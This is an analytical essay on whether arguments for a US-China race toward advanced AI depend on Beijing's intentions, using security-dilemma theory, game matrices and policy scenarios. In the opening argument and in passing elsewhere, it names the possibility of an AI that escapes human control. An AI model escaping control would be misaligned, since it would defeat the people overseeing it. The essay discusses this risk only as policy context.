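# Whether the case for an AI race with China depends on what China intends

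## The dispute and the terms it uses

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American arguments about how fast to develop it often turn on what China will do. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set out a line of reasoning that he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety:

1. America must slow its AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
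2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. Therefore America cannot slow down.

The third step is a claim about a particular foreign government. Thompson writes that very intelligent people around the AI industry have told him, more times than he can count, "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended an American strategy that depends on that claim. They may be asserting something they have no grounds for, or they may think they need no expertise because any large state in China's position would refuse to slow down, whatever its leaders wanted.

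The step "China will not slow down" is also ambiguous. It may mean that China would carry on even if the United States stopped, or only that China will not stop first. The conclusion follows from the first reading, but the second implies only that America cannot slow down alone, which leaves a joint slowdown possible. Choosing between the readings requires knowing how Beijing would react to American restraint, and the four steps contain no evidence about that.

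### Predicting a race and advising one

The race conclusion is the claim that the United States and China will, or should, compete to reach advanced AI first. "Advanced AI" usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable people, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Much of the urgency comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

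Claims that an AI race exists or will happen are separate from claims that a country should race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes that a barely controlled AI race between two superpowers already exists. A 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons predicted that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons. The AI and robotics researchers who signed it wanted to prevent that race. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* examines an argument for racing, which holds that if the United States wants the future to reflect its values, it has to build sufficiently powerful AI before its rivals do, especially China.

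A forecast that both countries will race gives an American president no reason to speed up if speed makes a loss of control more likely. Someone could also advise racing without believing that China is racing, if a lead is worth having for its own sake. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, but the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American security think tank, complains that the plan mentions China only twice and lacks geopolitical perspective. NIPP's own case for taking the competition seriously rests on China's "revisionist intentions", meaning a wish to overturn the existing international order.

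A race in this sense need not be an arms race as scholars usually define one. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) used Michael Wallace's definition, under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. American military spending on AI research was then about $5 billion, or 0.7 percent of the defence budget. The AI spending figures are out of date, but the distinction is still useful because two countries can compete hard over a general-purpose technology while private companies do most of the spending and few of them build weapons.

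### Four meanings of "intentions"

People who disagree about China's intentions in AI sometimes mean different things by the word. They may mean the government's goals. Beijing might want advanced AI to displace American power, or mainly to make its factories more productive. NIPP's phrase is a claim about the first kind of goal.

They may instead mean what the government believes about the technology. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan said that Americans, unlike China's political leadership, fit each new development into a story about whether AGI is close.

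"Intentions" can also refer to what a government is funding now. In this sense, the question is whether the Chinese state is putting large amounts of money and computing power into trying to build AGI, or into applications like those in its "AI+" plan, which promotes the use of AI in manufacturing and scientific research.

Finally, the word can refer to how a government would react to a rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, Michael Mazarr worries about what would happen if either the United States or China thought the other was about to achieve superintelligence. It is hard to predict from a government's current budget what it would do then.

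A government might want primacy and still spend little on AGI because its leaders do not believe that AGI is near. If they changed their minds, the spending could change quickly without any change in what the government wants. Solid evidence that Beijing is not funding a dash to superintelligence today would therefore not show how it would respond to an American one. Chinese companies' goals are also separate from the state's. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI developers, both name AGI as their goal.

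Even a correct judgment of what China intends may not stay correct. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders committed to the status quo cannot guarantee that their successors, or even they themselves, will stay committed to it.

### The security dilemma

The idea that states may end up in conflict without anyone intending it is much older than AI. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, John Herz (1950) described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has to worry about attack, so it gathers power. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more to worry about. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, the competition continues. Herz called this the security dilemma, in which two states arm against each other although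 neither wants conflict.

The historian Herbert Butterfield (1950) reached a very similar idea in the same period, in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*. He wrote that while a war lasts, each side sees only the sins of the enemy, but that long afterwards historians often find two parties, each partly in the right, caught in "a terrible predicament". He argued that ordinary greed and wilfulness are enough to produce terrible conflicts, without any special criminal.

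Jervis gives the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet also threatened every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing sees the same pattern in AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) recounts that Washington has tightened export controls and investment screening in the name of national security, and that China reads these measures as an attempt to contain it and deny it legitimate technological progress. If Beijing responds by speeding up its own programme, Washington has a new reason for alarm.

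AI may make the problem worse than earlier technologies did. Meserole (2018) noted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that strategists are unsure how a rival will use AI weapons and how powerful AI will eventually become. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and radar could do, but not how an enemy would combine them in battle.

Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, split the dilemma into two decisions. A government must first decide whether its rival is protecting itself or preparing for aggression, and then choose between deterrence and reassurance. If it is wrongly suspicious, it can create hostility that neither side intended, while too much trust can leave it open to coercion. On their account, a government that has concluded that its rival is a definite threat no longer faces a security dilemma but what they call a strategic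 challenge. Arguing for a race because Beijing is bent on domination is therefore different from arguing for one because nobody can tell what Beijing wants, and evidence against one argument may not weaken the other.

The existence of a security dilemma also does not settle how a state should respond to it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who holds that competing is sometimes a state's best strategy even when its rival will arm in response, and that restraint or arms control is better in other situations.

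Butterfield and Herz, who founded the idea of the security dilemma, disagreed about whether understanding it could help adversaries escape it. *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (Wheeler, 2008) shows that Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their mutual suspicion, while Herz thought two adversaries could come to see each other's apparently hostile behaviour as a defensive reaction to their own. The argument over China and AI is largely about the same question.

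### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two simple games make the disagreement more precise. In both, each government chooses once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the American ranking of the outcome and the second is the Chinese ranking, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race alone:

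| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China shows restraint (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same holds for China. Both therefore race and end up with their third choice, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a rabbit. Writers also call it a trust dilemma or an assurance game. Here each side would most like both to hold back:

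| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the best American choice is to do whatever China does. If each side expects the other to hold back, both do, and neither has a reason to change course. But if each expects the other to race, both race, even if both would prefer restraint.

The tables differ only in whether a government would rather race alone than see both sides hold back. That depends on what the government wants and on what it believes a lone winner would gain, which are two of the four meanings of "intentions". The first table describes a committed racer, which would race even if it were sure its rival would not, and the second describes a conditional racer, which would race only if it expected its rival to. Calling the contest with China a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes that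 Beijing would rather race alone than see both sides hold back.

Commentators do not always distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, says that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma in military AI, since both would be safer with restraint but each accelerates for fear of falling victim to the other. That fear is present in both kinds of dilemma. Jervis explains that the prisoner's dilemma also involves an offensive motive, the wish to take advantage of a rival who holds back. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing would be so dangerous to the racers themselves.

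Both tables leave out a good deal, including the fact that governments choose repeatedly. Jervis notes that when the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued more broadly that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. The games are most useful here for showing which assumptions an argument needs.

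### What "regardless of intentions" means

A conclusion about what the United States should do can hold regardless of China's intentions in two ways.

One is that the same action is best against every kind of rival. The kinds include committed racers, conditional racers and committed abstainers, which would not race even if they expected their rival to. With the American rankings in the prisoner's dilemma table, racing beats restraint whichever action China takes. If the American choice has no effect on the Chinese one, it therefore makes no difference which kind of rival China is. But if China is a conditional racer and can see American restraint and match it, the United States is choosing between mutual restraint (3) and a mutual race (2), and restraint is better. With the stag hunt rankings, racing is not best against every kind of rival even if the American choice has no effect on China's,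 because restraint is the best reply to a committed abstainer.

The other way is that no obtainable evidence could change the choice. Restraint might be the right policy towards some possible Chinese governments, but Washington would race anyway if it could never tell that it was facing one of them. Booth and Wheeler call the uncertainty between states "unresolvable", and they quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". But even if Washington can never be certain of China's intentions, evidence might still make it confident enough to choose restraint.

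How confident a country must be that its rival will hold back depends on what it could lose by holding back alone. Jervis's example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought that the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates replied that if the Russians got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". In AI, the comparable danger is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the first country to reach superintelligence dominate all the others. Someone who expects this will want a great deal of assurance before agreeing to wait, perhaps more than any inspection or spy could supply. Someone who expects a lead to be temporary or survivable could accept much weaker evidence about Beijing.

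If racing is the best choice against every kind of Chinese government, then no evidence about which kind the US faces could change that choice. But even if racing is not always best, the available evidence might still be too weak to change the choice, so the two claims have to be refuted differently. To refute the claim that racing is always best, a critic needs only one plausible kind of Chinese government against which racing is a mistake. To refute the claim that evidence could not change the choice, a critic has to identify evidence that Washington could actually obtain and that would be strong enough to change its decision.

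### The three views

The structural view is that uncertainty between rival states makes a race likely whatever China wants. The specialists' view, held by many scholars of Chinese politics and technology, is that accurate knowledge of China's aims changes which strategies are sensible. A third group opposes racing whatever China wants, because they think racing itself is too dangerous or would not deliver what its advocates expect.

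## The case that a race is likely whatever Beijing wants

The structural view comes from realism, a school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by their relative power and the lack of a world government. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago gave the view its best-known form in his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, a chapter he added to the 2014 edition, he lists the theory's five assumptions: no authority stands above states, all states have some ability to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states rank survival above every other goal, and states are reasonably good at working out how to survive. Mearsheimer concludes that great powers will compete for power even if they only want to be safe.

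Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published an influential version of the argument about AI in June 2024. He set it out in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Together, his claims and Mearsheimer's make the following argument:

1. No authority stands above the United States and China, so nobody can enforce a promise between them or rescue the loser.
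2. A state can use advanced AI to harm its rivals, even if it built the AI for another purpose.
3. Coming second may be irreversible.
4. Neither government can be sure of the other's aims, and those aims can change.
5. Both governments want above all to survive, and both will come to understand how much is at stake.
6. Therefore each will try to reach advanced AI first, even if neither wants to dominate the other.

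### Why the argument needs uncertainty

Intentions matter even in the structural view, as Mearsheimer argued in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), an interview in which he explained his disagreement with Kenneth Waltz, another leading realist. Waltz thought that anarchy and the wish to survive were enough to make states compete. Mearsheimer answered that states that wanted only to survive would have no reason to fear one another. They start competing only if there is some chance that another state is aggressive or will become so. He said it would deal his theory "a mortal blow" if someone could show that states can communicate their intentions to each other.

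Mearsheimer argues that a state can never learn enough about a rival to relax, not that competition is the best reply to every kind of rival. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato has also defended the claim that great powers cannot read each other's intentions. Mearsheimer's main reason is that observers can count weapons, but it is almost impossible to know who will lead a country in five years, let alone what those leaders will think about foreign policy. This reason seems weaker for a contest that might be over within a few years, while the present leaders are still in office. But if victory were permanent, their successors would inherit it, and nobody can know what those successors will intend.

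### Aschenbrenner on China

In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would take AGI seriously once its power became plain, and would then make an extraordinary effort to compete. He expected both governments to recognize that power from the same events, including the early automation of software engineering and the construction of trillion-dollar computing clusters. He did not claim that Beijing was already racing to AGI, and he thought American companies had bet far more on AI than Chinese ones and were well ahead. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

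He also argued that China had the means to catch up, because over the previous decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and because security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal their most important ideas. He was forecasting a change in what China's leaders believe, so low Chinese spending on AGI today does not refute him. The forecast could still be wrong, for instance if the events he listed took place and Beijing did not mobilise.

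Aschenbrenner supports his third premise, that coming second may be irreversible, by comparing it with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI systems improved themselves quickly enough, a lead of a few months might also be decisive.

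This is also why Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could hold. A government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, and a secret programme to build more would not have overturned the balance. If both had given up all their weapons, a small secret arsenal would have been decisive. He thinks a limit on AI would resemble an agreement to disarm completely.

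Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", but he then gives a long list of reasons to fear them, including the internment of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. A purely structural argument would work without this list. It would apply equally to a democratic China, and Beijing could use it to justify racing the United States. The list matters because the harm in coming second depends on what the winner does. Jervis likewise argues that defeat does a state less harm when the two sides have compatible ideologies or a common culture, and that the security dilemma is then milder. So even this version of the argument depends partly on a judgment about Chinese aims.

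### Whether AI makes the security dilemma worse

Jervis argued that the strength of a security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. If defence is cheaper, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race tends to settle down. The other variable is whether preparations for attack look different from preparations for defence. If they do, peaceful states can recognise each other, and they get some warning when a neighbour plans to attack. Jervis combined the two variables into four situations:

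| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

He thought Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous case. Its leaders believed that attackers had a large advantage. Trench warfare soon proved them wrong, but the belief had already encouraged them to arm and to mobilise early.

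The data centres that train AI models could create similar pressure to move early. Aschenbrenner expects the largest cluster to need about 100 gigawatts of power, which would make it a large, fixed target. He warns that states would have a strong incentive to disable a rival's clusters before the rival gained a lasting military advantage. Jervis observed that a state with vulnerable weapons has to use them before an enemy destroys them, and a government with vulnerable data centres might feel the same pressure.

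That danger is partly under governments' control. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that most measures to protect AI facilities add little to a country's power to attack, so they should not alarm a rival much. But a historical example from Jervis suggests that defences can sometimes make aggression easier. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister said that once his country had fortified its western border, France would be unable to help Central Europe. A well-protected data centre could likewise shelter a programme that a rival has good reason to fear.

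Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, doubts that anyone could tell from the outside whether a data centre's computing power serves civilian or military purposes. He is more hopeful about combining software inspection with special hardware that can verify how a system is being used.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, raise a different problem because a thief can copy them. Stealing a finished model could cost far less than developing one, which would give the attacker an advantage. But easy theft also weakens the case for racing, since a country gains less from a lead it cannot keep. Aschenbrenner responds that American companies must secure their weights at once. He also fears that a thief willing to take fewer precautions could use a stolen model to overtake its makers. Better security would be defensive, but it would also preserve the American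 lead that Beijing might fear.

Attack and defence are especially hard to tell apart in the models themselves. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that algorithms that manage supply chains can also coordinate swarms of armed drones. A state can pass off military work as civilian, and inspectors who tried to check would learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could reduce this problem by requiring military AI to run on distinct hardware or carry verifiable markers. Meserole adds that commercial markets reveal a good deal about what each country's AI can do, and that cutting trade between the two countries would remove that information.

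For now, then, AI belongs in the top row of the table. Which column it belongs in depends heavily on nuclear weapons. Jervis treated nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a strong defence, because neither side can attack without risking its own destruction. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could end this protection by locating submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and making missile defence much better. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, disagrees. He argues that a nuclear state without AGI still has many ways to respond, such as disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory.

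If Fearon is right, a country that came second could still deter an invasion, and the third premise would be much weaker. His argument is less reassuring about a crisis because, as Mueller points out, stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still strike first. False beliefs about AI can therefore be enough for the structural argument to hold, but governments can try to correct those beliefs.

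### The reply from other realists

Mearsheimer's theory is called offensive realism. Its main rival within the school, defensive realism, also starts from anarchy but is more optimistic about cooperation. Glaser (2003), a defensive realist, argues in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* that uncertainty about motives is an essential part of the security dilemma. A state can be more or less uncertain, so what it knows about its rival at the start and what it learns from dealing with that rival both affect how severe the dilemma is and whether competition makes sense.

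Glaser's example is Europe's attitude to the United States after the Cold War. The United States was far stronger than any other country, and no world government restrained it, but the large European states did not form an alliance against it. Glaser attributes this to their confidence that it had no hostile intentions toward them. He argues that a more united Europe had the resources to oppose the United States if it had seemed aggressive. The example is not clear evidence for his view, because the political scientist William Wohlforth explained Europe's behavior differently, arguing that the United States was too strong to oppose. Glaser regards the two explanations as complementary.

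Mearsheimer's own forecast about China also suggests that power alone does not determine which countries oppose each other. In 2014 he expected Russia to join India, Japan and others in helping the United States contain a rising China, but Russia has since moved closer to Beijing.

By Glaser's account, offensive realists favoured slowing China's economic growth and keeping its conventional and nuclear forces inferior, while defensive realists wanted more cautious policies. These included restraint on national missile defence, because such defences could make China fear losing its ability to retaliate. Applied to AI, defensive realism implies that learning more about China's motives could make a race more or less sensible, even though it starts from the same premise of anarchy as Mearsheimer's theory. It does not imply that China is harmless or that the two countries will avoid a race.

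### Whether a likely race is a wise one

Structural writers often move from saying that states will compete to saying that they should. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, separates the two claims when he criticises a later book by Glaser. He points out that Glaser's theory describes what rational states ought to do and does little to explain what they have done. Defensive realists think that great powers have often been reckless, and cite the wars that destroyed imperial Germany, imperial Japan and Nazi Germany. A defensive realist could therefore expect an AI race and still think it foolish.

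Mearsheimer replies that a government that takes Glaser's advice while others remain reckless would often have to seek a large advantage in power to protect itself, and might even have to consider preventive war. He argues that reckless states are harder to deter, allies may not arrive in time, and a rival that is sensible today may not stay so. He admits that these policies would probably frighten the reckless states and make them more aggressive. By this argument, Washington has a reason to compete in AI even if it thinks the race as a whole is a mistake.

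But even Mearsheimer does not think uncertainty always favours the most aggressive option. Interviewers asked him in 2006 whether his theory justified attacking Iraq before it could acquire nuclear weapons, since nobody could know what it would do with them later. He replied that he had preferred containment, even if that meant living with Iraqi nuclear weapons, because he had expected the war to be a disaster. He said the same weighing of harms and benefits had applied to China and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. On that reasoning, a government that cannot know what Beijing wants still has to consider the harm that racing could do.

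Aschenbrenner thinks some of those downsides are very serious. With a lead of only two months, he writes, the United States would have no margin for safety and would rush to build systems far more intelligent than people. With a lead of two years, it could use part of that time to make them safe, and could offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. His advice therefore works only if the United States wins by a wide margin. That depends on how Beijing would react, because an American sprint that caused China to sprint as well could produce the close race he most fears.

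### Four claims about a decisive advantage

Mateusz, who wrote *Counter considerations on AI arms races* for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the case for racing into four theses. Advocates usually defend only the last of them and take the others for granted:

- The theoretical thesis is that some form of AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- The beneficial hegemony thesis is that it would be good for the United States to gain that advantage first, other things being equal.
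- The practical thesis is that the United States can do so under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
- The race optimality thesis is that trying to do so is the best way for the United States to make its values prevail, even if its rivals respond with hostility.

Mateusz notes that many advocates say China would race anyway, so the United States should race too and not bother with diplomacy. If China would race anyway, that would answer one important objection to the race optimality thesis, which is that an American project, such as the AGI "Manhattan Project" that a congressional commission proposed in 2024, would provoke a Chinese one.

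The other three theses would still need separate arguments. Whether AI can produce a decisive advantage depends on technology and war, and China's determination to race has little bearing on it. The beneficial hegemony thesis depends on how American leaders would use power that nobody could check. Even the race optimality thesis would still require showing that racing is better than the alternatives. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, for example, the United States might be able to protect itself without trying to win.

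The practical thesis is open to doubt because being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to control it. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and the Iraq war that began in 2003, where the United States was far more powerful than its enemies but could not secure the governments it wanted. Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the 1991 Gulf War, in which better technology destroyed an Iraqi army in four days. But the United States had even better technology after 2003 and still could not impose a lasting political order in Iraq.

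Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would also provide robotic police and near-perfect surveillance, which the American forces in Iraq did not have. But his essay presents these as a dictator's tools, and using them to control China would be hard to reconcile with the values the United States was racing to protect. If the United States refused to use them, its lead might do little more than strengthen its negotiating position. Mateusz warns that a race without a decisive winner could leave both countries in a standoff like the Cold War, worse off than when they started.

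## The case that knowing Beijing's aims changes the right strategy

Someone can accept that the United States and China are rivals and that each has a reason to race, and still think American strategy should depend on what Beijing wants. Matt Sheehan takes roughly this position. He told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. He was responding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who warned that a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold the country in permanent subservience. Sheehan said that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe.

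Beijing's plans don't affect the best strategy in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But a single round is a good model of the race only if the winner's advantage is decisive, since the loser then gets no later chance to respond. If no lead is decisive, the two governments will keep facing the same choice, and restraint can be the better choice as long as each side reciprocates. The right strategy then depends on whether China would reciprocate.

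Expertise on China also helps in judging whether a lead could be decisive. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that it could be, because of China's technological record. If Chinese companies could reproduce an American breakthrough within months, the United States would have only those months to turn its lead into lasting dominance.

### What knowledge is worth

A small calculation shows when it is worth learning what kind of rival China is. Suppose Washington must choose between racing and restraint, and China is either a committed racer or a conditional racer. The payoffs to the United States are as follows, with illustrative numbers:

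| | China is a committed racer | China is a conditional racer |
|---|---|---|
| **United States races** | −4 | −4 |
| **United States holds back** | −10 | 0 |

If the United States races, China races too, whether it is a committed or a conditional racer, and the United States gets −4. If the United States holds back, it gets −10 against a committed racer, which races alone and wins, and 0 against a conditional racer, which also holds back.

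Let *p* be the chance that China is a committed racer. Restraint is then worth −10*p* on average and racing is worth −4, so racing is better only if *p* is above 40 percent. At 50 percent, restraint is worth −5, so Washington should race. But if Washington could first find out for certain which kind of rival it faced, it would race against a committed racer and get −4, and otherwise hold back and get 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is −2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 2, the gain over the −4 from racing without it.

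Knowing Beijing's aims is worth the most, 2.4, when *p* is 40 percent and the decision is closest. Its value falls as Washington grows more confident in either direction, and is 0.4 when *p* is 90 percent.

Knowing Beijing's aims can also be worth nothing. Suppose restraint against a conditional racer yields −5 instead of 0, perhaps because Beijing could not see that the Americans had stopped and so raced anyway. Racing is then better against both kinds of rival, so even perfect intelligence about Beijing's aims could not improve the American decision.

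Evidence about China's aims is never perfect, but it can still help Washington choose if it is accurate enough. With the original payoffs and a 50 percent chance of each kind, suppose that analysts identify China correctly 80 percent of the time. When they report a conditional racer, the chance that China is a committed one falls to 20 percent, and restraint is worth −2. Washington should hold back after that report and race after the opposite one. Its average result is then −3, which is 1 better than it could do without the advice. If the analysts were right only 60 percent of the time, their advice would be worth nothing, because a report of a conditional racer would still leave a 40 percent chance of a committed one, and restraint would be no better than racing.

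If a decisive strategic advantage were possible, analysts would have to be far more accurate to be useful. If holding back against a committed racer yielded −100, racing would be better whenever *p* was above 4 percent. Perfect knowledge would still be worth 2, but analysts who were right 96 percent of the time would be no use. Much therefore depends on whether Sheehan or Bessent is right about such an advantage.

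The technology critic Tristan Harris gave an example of a harmful misjudgment on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit he co-founded. In 1957 the Gaither Report warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 campaign and then greatly sped up the American nuclear build-up. By Harris's account, the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles at the time, and the report had put the number in the hundreds. He thinks the United States was right to take the Soviet Union seriously, but that better information might have left more room for diplomacy. Satellites eventually corrected this error about weapons, but they can't observe intentions, so evidence about China's aims is likely to be weaker and may not be enough to change the decision.

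### Triolo's case against the race framing

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks Washington chose an expensive strategy without learning enough about the country it wanted to slow down. His 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces American export controls to two ideas. One is "compute governance", which holds that the practical way to control AI is to control the chips that run it. The other is that the United States can hold back a rival by denying it a few "choke point" technologies. He writes that a general worry about the misuse of AI narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and that the first sweeping chip controls followed in October 2022. In his view, nobody tried to consult a broader group of people who understood Chinese politics, supply chains and the chip industry's plans.

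Triolo puts the damage to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. He also argues that safety rules can't work worldwide without China, and that the controls are driving it away.

Triolo most fears how Beijing would react to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks a government might attack its rival's data centres to avoid losing. Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, and Triolo writes that if Beijing thought American companies were using them to approach AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. A government could do either of these things without wanting global domination. In a comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Triolo doubted that the United States and China are "locked into a structural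 conflict", saying the idea depends on questionable assumptions about how the contest would end.

Parts of this case, such as the sales that chip companies lose, do not depend on China's aims. But whether those losses are worth bearing does, because delaying a government that was secretly racing to build superintelligence would justify large losses. Triolo and Sheehan both know China well but disagree about the controls. Triolo also thinks they will matter less as China makes more of its own chips. Sheehan said on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in late 2025 that they were full of holes but had still limited Chinese computing power on a large scale.

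Triolo recommends talks between the two governments on AGI, perhaps along with looser controls on chips for running AI models. He wants China to take full part in a revival of the international process that began at Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and Chinese companies to join the industry's safety forums. He also wants developers everywhere to publish their model weights, so that nobody has to guess how close a rival is to AGI. Publishing the weights would reassure a government that is nervous about its rivals, but it would also give the best American models to a government that is secretly racing.

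### Four possible Chinas

Jake Sullivan, who as President Biden's national security adviser oversaw the controls that Triolo criticises, also thinks that policy should vary with what China is doing. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) describes eight possible worlds, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. In two of them, superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and they differ only in whether China is racing. If it is, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. If it is not, they doubt that such a mobilisation would be necessary and think the United States could more comfortably slow down by itself so that safety work could keep up.

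If China is not racing, its reasons matter too. It might doubt that AGI is near, be content to follow closely behind the leader, or fear losing control of the technology. Or it might be racing in secret. The table below shows the probable effects of four American policies in each case. Governments can combine these attitudes, and different parts of the Chinese state may hold different ones.

| If China is... | Export controls | Unilateral slowdown | Verified agreement | Secret national project |
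|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconvinced that AGI is near** | Mainly hurt ordinary industry, but would hamper a later sprint | Fairly safe while the doubt lasts | Costs Beijing little, but it sees little need for inspectors | Builds a lead, but discovery could end the doubt |
| **Content to follow closely** | Help if following requires American chips | Leaves less to copy, but narrows the gap | Appeals to Beijing because it is behind | Gains little if the results leak |
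| **Racing in secret** | Most useful here | Most dangerous here | Works only if inspectors can find hidden sites | Guards against defeat, but neither side knows who is ahead |
| **Afraid of losing control** | May spoil talks, or give Washington something to trade | Beijing may match it | Most likely to work here | Adds fear of American domination to fear of the technology |

Export controls are most useful against a secret racer. Sheehan said on the podcast that he could not rule out a bunker in western China where the state was slowly accumulating chips. But he pointed out that China has a limited number of chips and is telling local officials to use AI in factories and hospitals. A secret project would have to compete with those uses, so scarcity slows it down and makes it harder to hide. Sullivan and Feldman think the effect of controls on a close follower depends on how China catches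 up. Chip controls would be nearly useless if China had good chips of its own, but could still delay it if it relied on stealing models or on distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one.

Chip controls could also make sense against a China that does not believe in AGI. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably start racing "overnight". Having fewer chips would then slow it down. But by that point the controls would have hurt Chinese industry for years, and they might have helped persuade Beijing that the technology was worth racing for.

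In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin, who has written with Triolo, calls the belief that China will not slow down if America does "complete BS". He would be right about some of these governments but badly wrong about a secret racer. A close follower would slow down partly automatically, because its labs would have less American work to copy. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on alignment and security. They might still carry on alone once they had caught up, so an American slowdown would delay them but not guarantee restraint. A government that feared losing control might take an American slowdown as confirming that the danger was real, and stop as well.

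How well an agreement would work depends even more on Beijing's motives. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the contest to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner with a huge head start should run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to call off the race. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would stay at the frontier of AI. They accept that each country would worry that the other was racing in secret, but argue that the most powerful systems will probably need industrial facilities too large to hide.

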